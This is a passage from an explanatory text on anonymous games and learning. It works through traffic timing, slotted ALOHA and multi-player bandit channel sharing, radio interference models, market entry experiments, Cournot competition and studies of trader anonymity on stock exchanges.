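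Departure times are harder to deal with. If Ana and Ben take the same road, but she leaves at seven and he leaves at half past, she may delay him, but he can hardly delay her. One remedy is to record the load on each link separately for each five-minute interval. For the grid, that makes 2,640 loads per hour instead of 220. The order of cars within an interval still matters, but probably much less. The remedy also requires people to leave at regular times. *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025), which uses the same two-route network, acknowledges that real drivers don't leave at the same time or take the same route every day.

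A local bottleneck can make the delay on one link depend on how many cars are on another. At a yield sign, for example, cars on one route have to wait for cars on the other. The game is still anonymous if the number of cars on each route determines everyone's travel time, but Rosenthal's potential no longer applies, because drivers can delay traffic on links they don't use. Anonymity fails when a queue backs up from a blocked exit, because each driver is delayed only by the cars that joined the queue ahead of her.

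The Ingolstadt and Provins simulations suggest that identifying a few vehicles individually may be enough. Computing marginal costs for every learning vehicle is slow, because 400 vehicles over 10,000 simulated days require four million extra runs. Psarou and colleagues therefore ranked the vehicles by how much the total travel time varied with each vehicle's route, and computed marginal costs only for those at the top. The resulting travel times were similar to those with marginal costs for all vehicles.

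## Wireless interference

A single extra transmitter can make a radio channel useless, whereas an extra car slows a road only a little. If two nearby devices transmit at once, the receiver may not be able to make out either signal. Some satellite links and networks of small sensors still use *slotted ALOHA*, one of the oldest ways to share a channel without a central schedule. It divides time into short slots, and in each slot every device decides independently whether to transmit.

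### One shared channel

Suppose N devices are all within range of one another and always have data to send. A transmission succeeds if no other device transmits in the same slot. Which other devices transmit doesn't matter, so the game is exactly anonymous.

If every device transmits with probability p, independently of the others, any given device succeeds in a slot with probability

p(1 − p)^(N−1),

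because it has to transmit while the other N − 1 stay silent. At most one device can succeed per slot, so the total *throughput*, the share of slots with a successful transmission, is N times this probability. Its derivative is

N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np),

which is positive when p is below 1/N and negative when p is above it. The best common probability is therefore 1/N. It gives a throughput of (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows. With ten devices, 39% of slots carry a successful transmission, 35% are empty, and collisions ruin the other 26%.

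MacKenzie and Wicker, in *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, study selfish devices. A success pays 1, every attempt costs c (in battery power, for example), and waiting pays nothing. If all devices randomise with the same probability in equilibrium, transmitting must be worth exactly as much as waiting, so

(1 − p)^(N−1) = c.

The table shows what this means for ten devices. The best common probability is 0.10, with a throughput of 0.39.

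| Cost of an attempt | Selfish probability of transmitting | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

If the penalty c for each attempt is small, the devices transmit too often, because a device loses nothing by ruining another's transmission. Much of the channel goes unused if c is large. For large numbers of devices, MacKenzie and Wicker find that selfish behavior gives a throughput of −c ln c, which peaks at 1/e when c = 1/e.

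As in the earlier three-player channel game, each device has an average payoff of zero in this equilibrium. With c = 0.2, each of the ten devices could average about 0.02 per slot if they all transmitted with probability 0.066 instead of 0.16.

As before, one device always transmitting while the others always wait is also an equilibrium, with a throughput of 1. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (Antoniadis, Fdida and colleagues, 2012) compares the two-device case to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. It also studies devices that give some weight to the others' throughput. These devices transmit less, which helps when the channel is overloaded but wastes capacity when demand is low.

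This is a potential game, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) notes. Apart from a constant, the potential is the probability that at least one device transmits, minus the expected cost of all attempts. Like Rosenthal's potential, it doesn't measure welfare, because the probability term counts a collision the same as a success.

The reward from transmitting isn't linear in the number of other devices that transmit, because one other device is enough to ruin the transmission and more make it no worse. So, as in Ana's card game, the average count isn't enough to work out the expected reward.

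### Devices that learn when to transmit

A device can learn how often the channel is free by trying to transmit, without counting its rivals. Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?*, simulated networks of different sizes for 30,000 slots. A device received 1 for a success, −1 for a collision and 0 for waiting. It observed only its own results, not how many devices transmitted, and it didn't know how many other devices there were.

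Under the most successful learning rule, devices shifted probability toward actions that had recently done better than average. In large networks, throughput came close to 1/e, and the devices shared it almost equally. They scored above 0.93 on a fairness index that is 1 for equal shares and 1/N if one device gets everything. With one version of another rule, Thompson sampling, a single device typically took over the channel and throughput was close to 1, so between them the simulations came close to both kinds of equilibrium.

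The rewards in this study make the selfish equilibrium unusually good. Halving them gives the game above with c = 1/2. For 20 devices, the equilibrium throughput is 0.36, compared with 0.38 for the best common probability. If the penalty for a collision were 0.1 instead of 1, the equilibrium throughput would be only 0.22. The good result may therefore be due as much to the collision penalty as to the learning rule.

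Several baselines worked well only for certain numbers of devices. A standard method that makes devices wait after collisions did well with five or ten. In another, devices learned to use separate slots in a repeating cycle of 20. This wasted no slots when there were exactly 20 devices, but throughput dropped for other numbers. (The limit of 1/e applies only to devices that randomise independently, not to devices that take turns.)

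Zhao and Dai (2025) developed another baseline in *Throughput-Optimal Random Access*. Each device has one transmit action and L wait actions. It takes the action with the highest estimated reward and breaks ties at random. All estimates start at zero, so a device initially transmits with probability 1/(L + 1). With N devices, setting L to N − 1 gives the best common probability, but this requires knowing N. Szczech and colleagues set L to 19 and found that this baseline matched their own method with 20 devices and did worse with more or fewer.

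In another version, a device that succeeds keeps transmitting until repeated failures reset its estimate to zero. Devices can then hold the channel for long stretches, which raises throughput far above 1/e. Zhao and Dai calculate that 100 devices can reach a throughput of 0.915 with a fairness index of 0.99 over ten million slots. If the receiver announces every success, and every device gets a reward of 1 whenever any of them succeeds, throughput can rise to 0.998. This shared reward depends only on whether exactly one device transmits, so the game becomes self-anonymous. The devices don't observe counts in this version either, but the best L depends on the number of devices.

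### Choosing among channels

If there are k channels and each device picks one, a device needs only the count on its own channel, just as Ana needed only the count on her own road. If any collision destroys all the messages involved, a device needs only k numbers, one for the quality of each channel when it is free.

Researchers call the problem of learning these numbers while avoiding collisions a *multi-player bandit*. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes the standard model, which has at least as many channels as devices. A device alone on a channel gets a random reward, and devices that share one get 0. With *collision sensing*, a device can tell whether it collided. With *no sensing*, it observes only its reward, so a zero could mean a collision or a bad channel.

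Unlike in earlier sections, regret here means the total reward the whole group loses over T rounds, compared with the best way to give every device its own channel. Devices that ignore one another and each run an ordinary bandit algorithm often do well, but in some runs they keep losing reward at a constant rate.

Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, solve this with a method called Musical Chairs, which uses collision sensing.

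1. For T₀ rounds, all devices pick channels at random. Each records its average reward on every channel and how often it collides.
2. Each device uses its collisions to estimate N, the number of devices.
3. Each device picks at random among the N channels that look best, until it finds one without a collision. It then stays there.

The second step works because a device avoids a collision only if none of the others picks its channel, which has probability (1 − 1/k)^(N−1). If a device collides in a share q of the rounds, it therefore estimates N as

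1 + log(1 − q)/log(1 − 1/k),

rounded to the nearest whole number. With ten channels, a device should collide in 27% of rounds if there are four devices and in 34% if there are five. After 1,000 rounds, a device in a group of four gets the right number about 99% of the time, without having observed anyone else's choice.

If T₀ is large enough, then with high probability all devices estimate N correctly and identify the N best channels. Their expected regret is then at most

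T₀ · N + 2e² · N²,

however long they go on playing. The required T₀ grows as the gap in quality between the Nth-best channel and the next one shrinks. Suppose four devices share ten channels, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the gap is just over 0.1. For a probability of 95%, the theorem asks for about 144,000 rounds of random choices, which could cost the group up to 575,000 in reward. Finding separate channels afterwards costs at most 236 on average.

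If devices come and go, Rosenski and colleagues restart the method at regular intervals, using a shared clock. With x arrivals and departures in total, regret grows roughly as √(xT).

Devices can also use collisions to communicate. If two devices agree when one of them will send a message, a collision can stand for a 1 and no collision for a 0. They can then share what they have learned about the channels and do almost as well as a central controller, whose regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Although the rewards are anonymous, the devices first have to number themselves so that they know whose turn it is to send. Boursier and Perchet consider most of these methods unrealistic because they need precise timing and a lot of communication.

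The problem is harder if devices can't detect collisions and channel quality can change arbitrarily from round to round. Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke achieved a regret of order T^(3/4) for two players and conjectured that, without shared random numbers, no method could do better than T^(2/3). *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) refutes the conjecture with a regret of order √T. At this rate, quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the regret, while at T^(3/4) it nearly triples it.

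In some systems, devices that share a channel get a lower rate instead of nothing. A device then has to learn how the rate depends on the number of users. If each additional user lowers the rate by much more than the random noise, the device's rewards on a channel fall into separate clusters, one for each number of users, and the device can infer that number from its reward. Boursier and Perchet object that this requires rewards with almost no noise.

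They also report a test in a real network in Rennes, France, where a device used a bandit algorithm to choose among three channels. After only 129 transmissions, it did twice as well as devices that chose at random. The test shows that a single device can benefit from learning, but not whether many learning devices can coordinate.

### When distance matters

In all these models, every rival on a channel does the same harm. Real signals fade with distance. Southwell, Huang and Shou (2012), in *Congestion Games on Weighted Directed Graphs, with Applications to Spectrum Sharing*, use a standard formula for the highest rate a receiver can get on a channel of bandwidth B:

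B · log₂(1 + S/(W + I)).

S is the power of the intended signal at the receiver, W is background noise, and I is the interference from all other transmitters on the channel. Each of these transmitters adds its power multiplied by the *channel gain*, the fraction of that power that reaches the receiver. In the simulations, the gain at distance d is 1/d⁴, so a transmitter 50 metres away causes 16 times as much interference as one of the same power 100 metres away.

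Suppose Ana's laptop is 20 metres from her router, the channel is 20 MHz wide, and all transmitters have a power of 100 milliwatts, as in those simulations.

| Other transmitters on Ana's channel | Ana's maximum rate (megabits per second) |
|---|---|
| One, 100 metres away | 186 |
| One, 50 metres away | 106 |
| Both | 105 |

The first two rows each have one rival, but the rates are very different. Adding the farther rival makes almost no difference when the nearer one is already there. Rosenthal's congestion games can't represent this because, as *Congestion games with resource reuse and applications in spectrum sharing* (2009) points out, a user's payoff depends on who the other users are.

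The game can still be anonymous if the devices keep moving. MacKenzie and Wicker consider a receiver that can pick out the nearest transmitter if the second-nearest is more than β times as far away. If the transmitters' positions are random and change independently in every slot, this happens with probability 1/β², regardless of which devices are transmitting. With β = 2, one of the colliding messages gets through a quarter of the time, and it is equally likely to be any sender's. This averaging doesn't help in an office where the same router is next to Ana's desk every day.

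### Neighbours, distance bands and weighted sums

One way to keep using counts is to count only nearby devices. *Spectrum Sharing as Spatial Congestion Games* (2010) adds a graph that links devices close enough to interfere with each other, so a device's reward depends on how many of its neighbours use the same channel. For a device with d neighbours and k channels, the reward table needs only k(d + 1) entries. Distant devices can share a channel without loss, as they can in reality.

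But the graph treats all neighbours alike and ignores everyone else. Sixteen transmitters at 100 metres together interfere as much as one at 50 metres, yet a graph that links only devices within 75 metres leaves out all sixteen. A game on a graph may also have no pure equilibrium. Milchtaich's theorem guarantees one when everyone interferes equally with everyone else, even if players have different tastes, but Southwell and colleagues cite a game on a graph with five players and three channels that has none.

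*Distributed Learning in Markovian Restless Bandits over Interference Graphs* (2025) also uses such graphs. In its model, a cell of a mobile network gets nothing if a neighbouring cell uses the same channel, and channel quality changes over time.

A finer method is to count devices separately in each of several distance bands, which works like sorting players into types. The bands must be narrow to be accurate, because interference falls with the fourth power of distance. If interference is to vary by at most a factor of two within a band, the band's outer edge can be only 19% farther away than its inner edge, so covering distances from 10 to 200 metres takes 18 bands. If Ana has 20 rivals, with at least one in every band, her table for a channel is still at least half as long as one that identifies each rival. Two or three wide bands would make her table much shorter but give her only a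 rough idea of her rate.

The third option is to replace the count with the weighted sum I. This loses no information about rates in Southwell and colleagues' model, because the rate on a given channel depends on the other devices only through I. A transmitter has a different weight for every receiver, unlike a truck counted as two cars, which has the same weight for every driver. A network of 20 transmitter–receiver pairs therefore has 380 weights. Ana doesn't have to know them if her receiver can measure the total interference on a channel. But she can't list all possible values of I in a table, so she has to know the formula for her rate or fit a curve to her past rates.

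Whether devices that use weighted sums reach an equilibrium depends largely on symmetry. Suppose any two devices cause each other equal interference, and all k channels are equally good. If a device moves from a channel where it receives interference x to one where it receives y < x, the interference it receives and, by symmetry, the interference it causes both fall by x − y. The total across all devices therefore falls by 2(x − y), so devices that switch one at a time to reduce their own interference must eventually reach an equilibrium. At equilibrium, no device receives more than 1/k of the interference it would receive if everyone used its channel, because otherwise it would receive less on another channel.

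Without symmetry, there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose three devices in a circle share two channels, and each receives interference only from the device before it. They face the same problem as Milchtaich's three drivers with vehicles of different sizes.

Interference is roughly symmetric if all transmitters have equal power and the pairs are much farther apart than each transmitter is from its own receiver. Southwell and colleagues simulated 20 pairs with five channels in squares between 50 and 500 metres wide. The devices usually reached an equilibrium within 200 switches, but some runs took more than 1,000 and others didn't finish. The devices settled more easily in larger squares, where interference is more symmetric. They always switched to a channel that was better for them, so the simulations don't show how long it would take to learn which channels are better.

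Wi-Fi devices can also change how strongly they transmit, which changes the weights. In *Decentralized Spatial Reuse Optimization in Wi-Fi* (2026), each access point chooses its transmit power and how sensitive it is to other signals when checking whether the channel is free. Its reward depends on what all the access points choose, but it learns only from its own reward and doesn't use counts.

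## Markets

A truckload of gravel lowers the market price by the same amount whoever delivers it. A firm's profit in a single round is therefore usually anonymous, unlike radio interference, which is stronger from a nearby transmitter. The firm may need to know only how many rivals it has, how much they sell in total, or how large their orders are. Rivals' identities can still matter when they help the firm predict what will happen next.

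### Whether to enter

In a *market entry game*, N players decide at the same time whether to enter a market or stay out. If m players enter, each of them earns

v + r(c − m),

where c is the market's capacity. Everyone who stays out earns v. For a player who expects x others to enter, entering is worth r(c − 1 − x) more than staying out. This is linear in x, so the expected number of other entrants is all a player needs.

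In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) studied the game with six players, v = $8, r = $2 and c = 2.1.

| Number of entrants | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each entrant earns | $10.20 | $8.20 | $6.20 | $4.20 | $2.20 | $0.20 |

In a pure equilibrium, two players enter and four stay out. There are 15 of these, one for each pair of entrants. In another equilibrium, every player enters with probability (c − 1)/(N − 1) = 0.22, so 1.32 players enter on average. In other equilibria, only some players randomise.

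Learning tends to make players' entry probabilities diverge. Suppose all six players enter with probability 0.22, and then Ana raises hers to 0.32 while Ben lowers his to 0.12. Ana now expects 1.0 other entrants, so she earns 20 cents more by entering than by staying out and has reason to enter even more often. Ben expects 1.2, so he would earn 20 cents less by entering and has reason to enter even less often. But if all six raise their probability to 0.32, each expects 1.6 others and earns a dollar less by entering, so they all have reason to lower it again.

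Duffy and Hopkins prove that if c is not a whole number, players who repeat actions that have brought high rewards will almost surely end up in a pure equilibrium. Some players then always enter and the rest never do, which the researchers call *sorting*. A randomized version of fictitious play ends up close to such an equilibrium if players respond strongly enough to differences in reward.

Perepelitsa (2015), in *The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting*, estimates heuristically that in large populations the total number of entrants settles long before the players sort. Let h be the amount by which each entrant above or below capacity changes a player's inclination to enter. With N players, the number of entrants approaches capacity in about 1/(Nh) rounds, while sorting takes about 1/(Nh²). For 100 players and h = 0.001, that is 10 rounds and 10,000 rounds. One player hardly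 affects the total in such a large group, so differences between players arise mostly from luck. Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026), in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*, prove for a continuous approximation of this learning rule that entry settles near capacity and players sort, but only for some parameter values.

### What people do

Daniel Kahneman, who ran an early version of the game, said the results "struck me as magical", as Bejarano and Shortle quote him. Within a few trials, the number of entrants was within one or two of the equilibrium, but he couldn't find any sensible strategy in the participants' choices.

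Later experiments found similar results. In a 1998 study by Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport, groups of 12 played for 20 rounds. Duffy and Hopkins report that these players moved closer to the equilibrium in which everyone randomises, and that average entry approached its equilibrium level faster when players had more information. In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, also from 1998, the total number of entrants fitted equilibrium extremely well, but players differed a great deal from one another and practice didn't reduce the differences. Sorting had little chance to develop in either experiment, because 20 rounds are probably too few and the capacity kept changing during the large groups' 100 rounds.

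Duffy and Hopkins therefore had nine groups of six students play the game above, unchanged, for 100 rounds. In three groups, players saw only their own rewards and didn't know that they were playing against other people. In three others, players knew the reward formula and saw how many players had entered. In the last three, they also saw what each player had done, listed by ID number.

| | Own reward | Number of entrants | Every player's choice |
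|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of entrants, last 50 rounds | 1.83 | 2.25 | 2.09 |
| Inequality of entry, last 10 rounds | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Groups in a pure equilibrium at the end | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The inequality measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.67 if only two players ever enter. Players who saw just their own rewards came fairly close to sorting, but only near the end.

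Once people knew the formula and the number of entrants, they responded to what they would have earned by entering, even in rounds when they had stayed out. But they sorted no better, and they entered slightly too often.

The ID numbers changed how the groups played. One group settled on a pure equilibrium from round 54 and another from round 85, while the third stayed at one for only seven rounds. Neither learning rule predicts this, because the only information either uses about the other players is how many entered. With only three groups in each condition, some of the difference could be luck.

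One explanation is that players wanted a reputation for always entering. In the group that settled first, three players competed for the two places, and their rewards averaged only $6.20 in rounds 31 to 40. Then one of them dropped out. The two winners had each given up $1.80 a round for ten rounds, and a place in the market earns only 20 cents a round more than staying out, so they needed 90 rounds to recover the loss and had only 60 left. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of players trying to build such a reputation. A simpler possibility is that players who can see which others always enter find out sooner that the places are taken.

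Another experiment with six players, *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, found that behaviour also depended on whether the experimenters kept the same groups or reshuffled them.

### When only the total matters

In *Cournot competition*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Take N gravel firms that pay $10 for each load they deliver. The price of a load is $100 minus the average number of loads per firm, so demand grows with the number of firms. If the other firms deliver S loads in total, a firm that delivers q loads earns

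q · (90 − (S + q)/N).

The sum S replaces the counts. For any given q, the profit is linear in S, so the expected total is enough. (It stops being enough if deliveries might become so large that the price hits zero and can't fall further.)

The firm's best response is q = (90N − S)/2. In equilibrium each firm delivers 90N/(N + 1) loads, and the price is 10 + 90/(N + 1) dollars.

Knowing the total doesn't guarantee that firms reach equilibrium. Suppose every firm delivers d loads too many one month, and all of them respond to that month's total. Each firm's rivals delivered (N − 1)d too many, so the next month each firm delivers (N − 1)d/2 too few. The error changes sign every month. With two firms it also halves, with three it stays the same size, and with four or more it grows until some limit on deliveries stops it. Like the drivers who all changed roads together, these firms overshoot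 because they all respond at once, and it again helps if only a few adjust at a time.

A *price-taker* is a firm that ignores its own effect on the price. Price-takers expand as long as the price is above their cost, so here each would deliver 90 loads and the price would be $10. A firm that took its effect into account could cut its deliveries to 45. That would raise the price by 45/N dollars and increase the firm's profit from zero to 45 · 45/N = 2,025/N dollars.

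| Firms | Equilibrium price | Gain from deviating if all are price-takers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40.00 | $1,012.50 |
| 10 | $18.18 | $202.50 |
| 100 | $10.89 | $20.25 |
| 1,000 | $10.09 | $2.03 |

Price-taking is thus an ε-equilibrium, and ε shrinks as the market grows. Like the mean-field approximation, price-taking ignores each firm's own influence on the price. The mean-field approximation also ignores random variation, but this causes no error here because the firms don't randomise.

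*Compressed Equilibrium in Large Repeated Games of Incomplete Information* (Kalai and Shmaya, 2013) studies players who make both simplifications. These players don't average over uncertainty that affects everyone at once. A gravel firm that doesn't know whether there will be a building boom can replace its rivals' deliveries with their expected value in a boom and their expected value in a slump. But it has to keep the two cases separate, much as Ana had to in Herdford, where all the other drivers chose the same road.

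Longer games need more players for this to work, because every round is another chance for the actual outcome to stray from its average. Kalai and Shmaya's guarantee for a game of m rounds requires more than m^(2+δ) players for some δ > 0. For 100 rounds, this means more than 10,000 players.

### Large markets in hindsight

If everyone enters a market at random, some people will usually regret their choice once they see how many others entered. By Kalai's result, described earlier, these regrets are almost always small in large games. For any ε > 0, the probability that anyone's regret exceeds ε in an equilibrium with n players is at most A · Bⁿ, for some constants A and B with B < 1.

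The same constants work for a whole family of games if the rewards in the family are *uniformly equicontinuous*. This means that for every ε there is a single δ such that changing the proportions of players choosing each action by less than δ changes any reward by at most ε, however many players there are.

Suppose the capacity in an entry game is half the number of players, and each player enters with a probability of about one half. In one version, each additional entrant lowers the reward by $2, however many players there are. In the other, each additional percentage point of the population that enters lowers the reward by $2. With 100 players, the two versions are the same.

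| | 100 players | 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from capacity | 5 entrants | 50 entrants |
| Typical regret at $2 per entrant | $10 | $100 |
| Typical regret at $2 per percentage point | $10 | $1 |

The first version violates the continuity condition. With 10,000 players, a change of one percentage point in entry means 100 entrants and changes the reward by $200, and this effect grows with the number of players. In the second version, which satisfies the condition, the probability that someone could have gained more than $10 is about 23% with 100 players and less than 10^−20 with 10,000.

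The proof combines two facts. In a large population, the proportions of players choosing each action almost always end up close to what players expected. And if rewards are continuous, the gain from switching actions hardly varies between outcomes that are close together, so a choice that was best on average is nearly best in each of them. Kalai points out that rewards need to be continuous only near the expected outcome. The result still holds if a price collapses when 90% of players enter, as long as about 50% are expected to.

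In the second version, almost any random pattern of entry is already close to a pure equilibrium. Players in such a large market have little to gain from sorting into those who always enter and those who always stay out. Kalai also compares these equilibria to the *rational expectations* equilibria of economics, because traders who learn what everyone did would have little reason to change their choices.

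### Orders of different sizes

On a stock exchange, the price responds to *net order flow*, the number of shares that traders want to buy minus the number they want to sell. If three traders want to buy 100 shares each and a fourth wants to sell 1,000, buyers outnumber sellers three to one, but the net order flow is −700 and the price tends to fall.

As in the gravel market, a single total replaces the counts, in this case net order flow. If each trader can buy or sell up to ten blocks of shares, or do nothing, 20 other traders can produce about 1.4 × 10^11 count vectors but only 401 values of net order flow.

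Suppose the price starts at p and rises by λ for every block of net buying, and a block turns out to be worth V. If the others' net order flow is S, an order for q blocks earns Ana

q · (V − p − λ(S + q)).

This has the same form as the gravel firm's profit. If Ana knows V, she again needs only the expected value of S. If the price responded less than proportionally to large imbalances, she would need the whole distribution of S. In either case the sizes of the orders matter, but not who places them.

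### When it matters who is trading

Ana usually doesn't know what a share is worth, and other people's orders can help her find out. Suppose it is worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability. Dev knows which, and buys if it is worth $110 and sells if it is worth $90. Eve tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. Ana sees one order to buy and one to sell, each for a single share.

| Orders | Ana's estimate if she sees names | Ana's estimate if she doesn't |
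|---|---|---|
| Dev buys, Eve sells | $110 | $100 |
| Dev sells, Eve buys | $90 | $100 |

The counts, the order sizes and the net order flow are the same in both rows. For a given share value, Ana's profit is anonymous, but she can't work out that value without the traders' names.

Names can also reveal future orders. If a pension fund sells a large holding in a hundred small orders, a trader who recognises the first few as the fund's can sell before the rest arrive.

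Several exchanges have stopped showing the names of traders who place orders, so researchers can check whether other traders had been using them. A common measure of trading costs is the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the lowest price at which one can buy and the highest at which one can sell. Until April 2001, traders on the Paris exchange could see who had placed each waiting order. Foucault, Moinas and Theissen (2007), in *Does Anonymity Matter in Electronic Limit Order Markets?*, found that spreads were significantly smaller after the exchange hid this information. Spreads also became less useful for predicting how much prices would vary, as one would expect if some traders know more than others about future volatility.

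In London, the reform hid brokers' identities after the trade, even from each other. *Trading anonymity and order anticipation* (Friederich and Payne, 2014) found that trading became much cheaper and easier. The improvement was largest in stocks with heavily concentrated trading. The paper concludes that others had used names to recognise large traders and anticipate their orders, as in the pension fund example.

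According to *Anonymous Trading in Equities* (Meling, 2021), a similar reform in Oslo reduced spreads by 40% and increased trading volume by more than 50%. Institutions did most of the additional trading, while small private investors didn't change their behaviour.

Hiding names doesn't always help a market. In one studied by Krug, Swan and Westerholm (2018), volume fell 12% after brokers' names were hidden on waiting orders, and another 8% after they were hidden on completed trades. Trading became cheaper when names returned to completed trades. Hiding names may also change who trades. Reiss and Werner cite an earlier comparison of trading venues for Nasdaq stocks, which found that the anonymous venues attracted better-informed traders and their trades had larger lasting effects on prices.

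The studies disagree about whether anonymity is good for a market, but they all suggest that traders had been learning something from the names that they couldn't learn from the orders alone.

### Punishing a particular firm

When the same firms meet repeatedly, their identities can matter even if nobody has private information. In Duffy and Hopkins's game, the six players would earn the most if they took turns being the only entrant. Each would then average $8.37 a round. If two players always entered and the others never did, the average across all six would be $8.07.

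But a player can gain 20 cents by entering out of turn. If Chloe also enters on Ana's turn, Ana's reward falls from $10.20 to $8.20. If everyone can see who entered, the group can give Chloe's next turn to Ana. Chloe then loses $2.20 after gaining only 20 cents, Ana recovers her loss, and nobody else loses money.

If the players see only that two people entered, Ana knows that somebody cheated but not who. The group can still threaten to stop taking turns, which may deter Chloe. But carrying out the threat would also punish Ana and the four others who did nothing wrong, and a single mistake could end the cooperation.

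A learner that stores only counts can't tell who entered out of turn, even if the names are visible. Its memory is the same whether it was Chloe or Dev, so it has to respond to both in the same way. It can't follow the rule "whoever cheats loses their next turn", even though the reward in every round is anonymous. Cooperation may still be possible by other means, since Yoon's folk theorem shows that patient players can cooperate in an anonymous environment. Duffy and Hopkins saw no sign of turn-taking in any of their groups, including those that could see who entered.

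Firms increasingly use software to set prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) cites 2020 work by Calvano and colleagues in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. High prices alone don't show that the algorithms single out particular rivals for punishment. In a market with two firms, each firm has only one rival, so the question doesn't arise.

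In a market with three or more firms, a learner has to choose whether to record which rival took each action or only how many did. With two rivals, recording only the counts saves at most half of the memory, and a firm that cheats is easiest to identify in such a small market. With a hundred firms, counting saves far more memory, and the identities are less useful. One firm's extra deliveries barely move the price, and if rivals see only a price that also varies for other reasons, they can't tell that anyone deviated. In Kalai and Shmaya's equilibria for such games, players can ignore the future and choose what is best in the current round.
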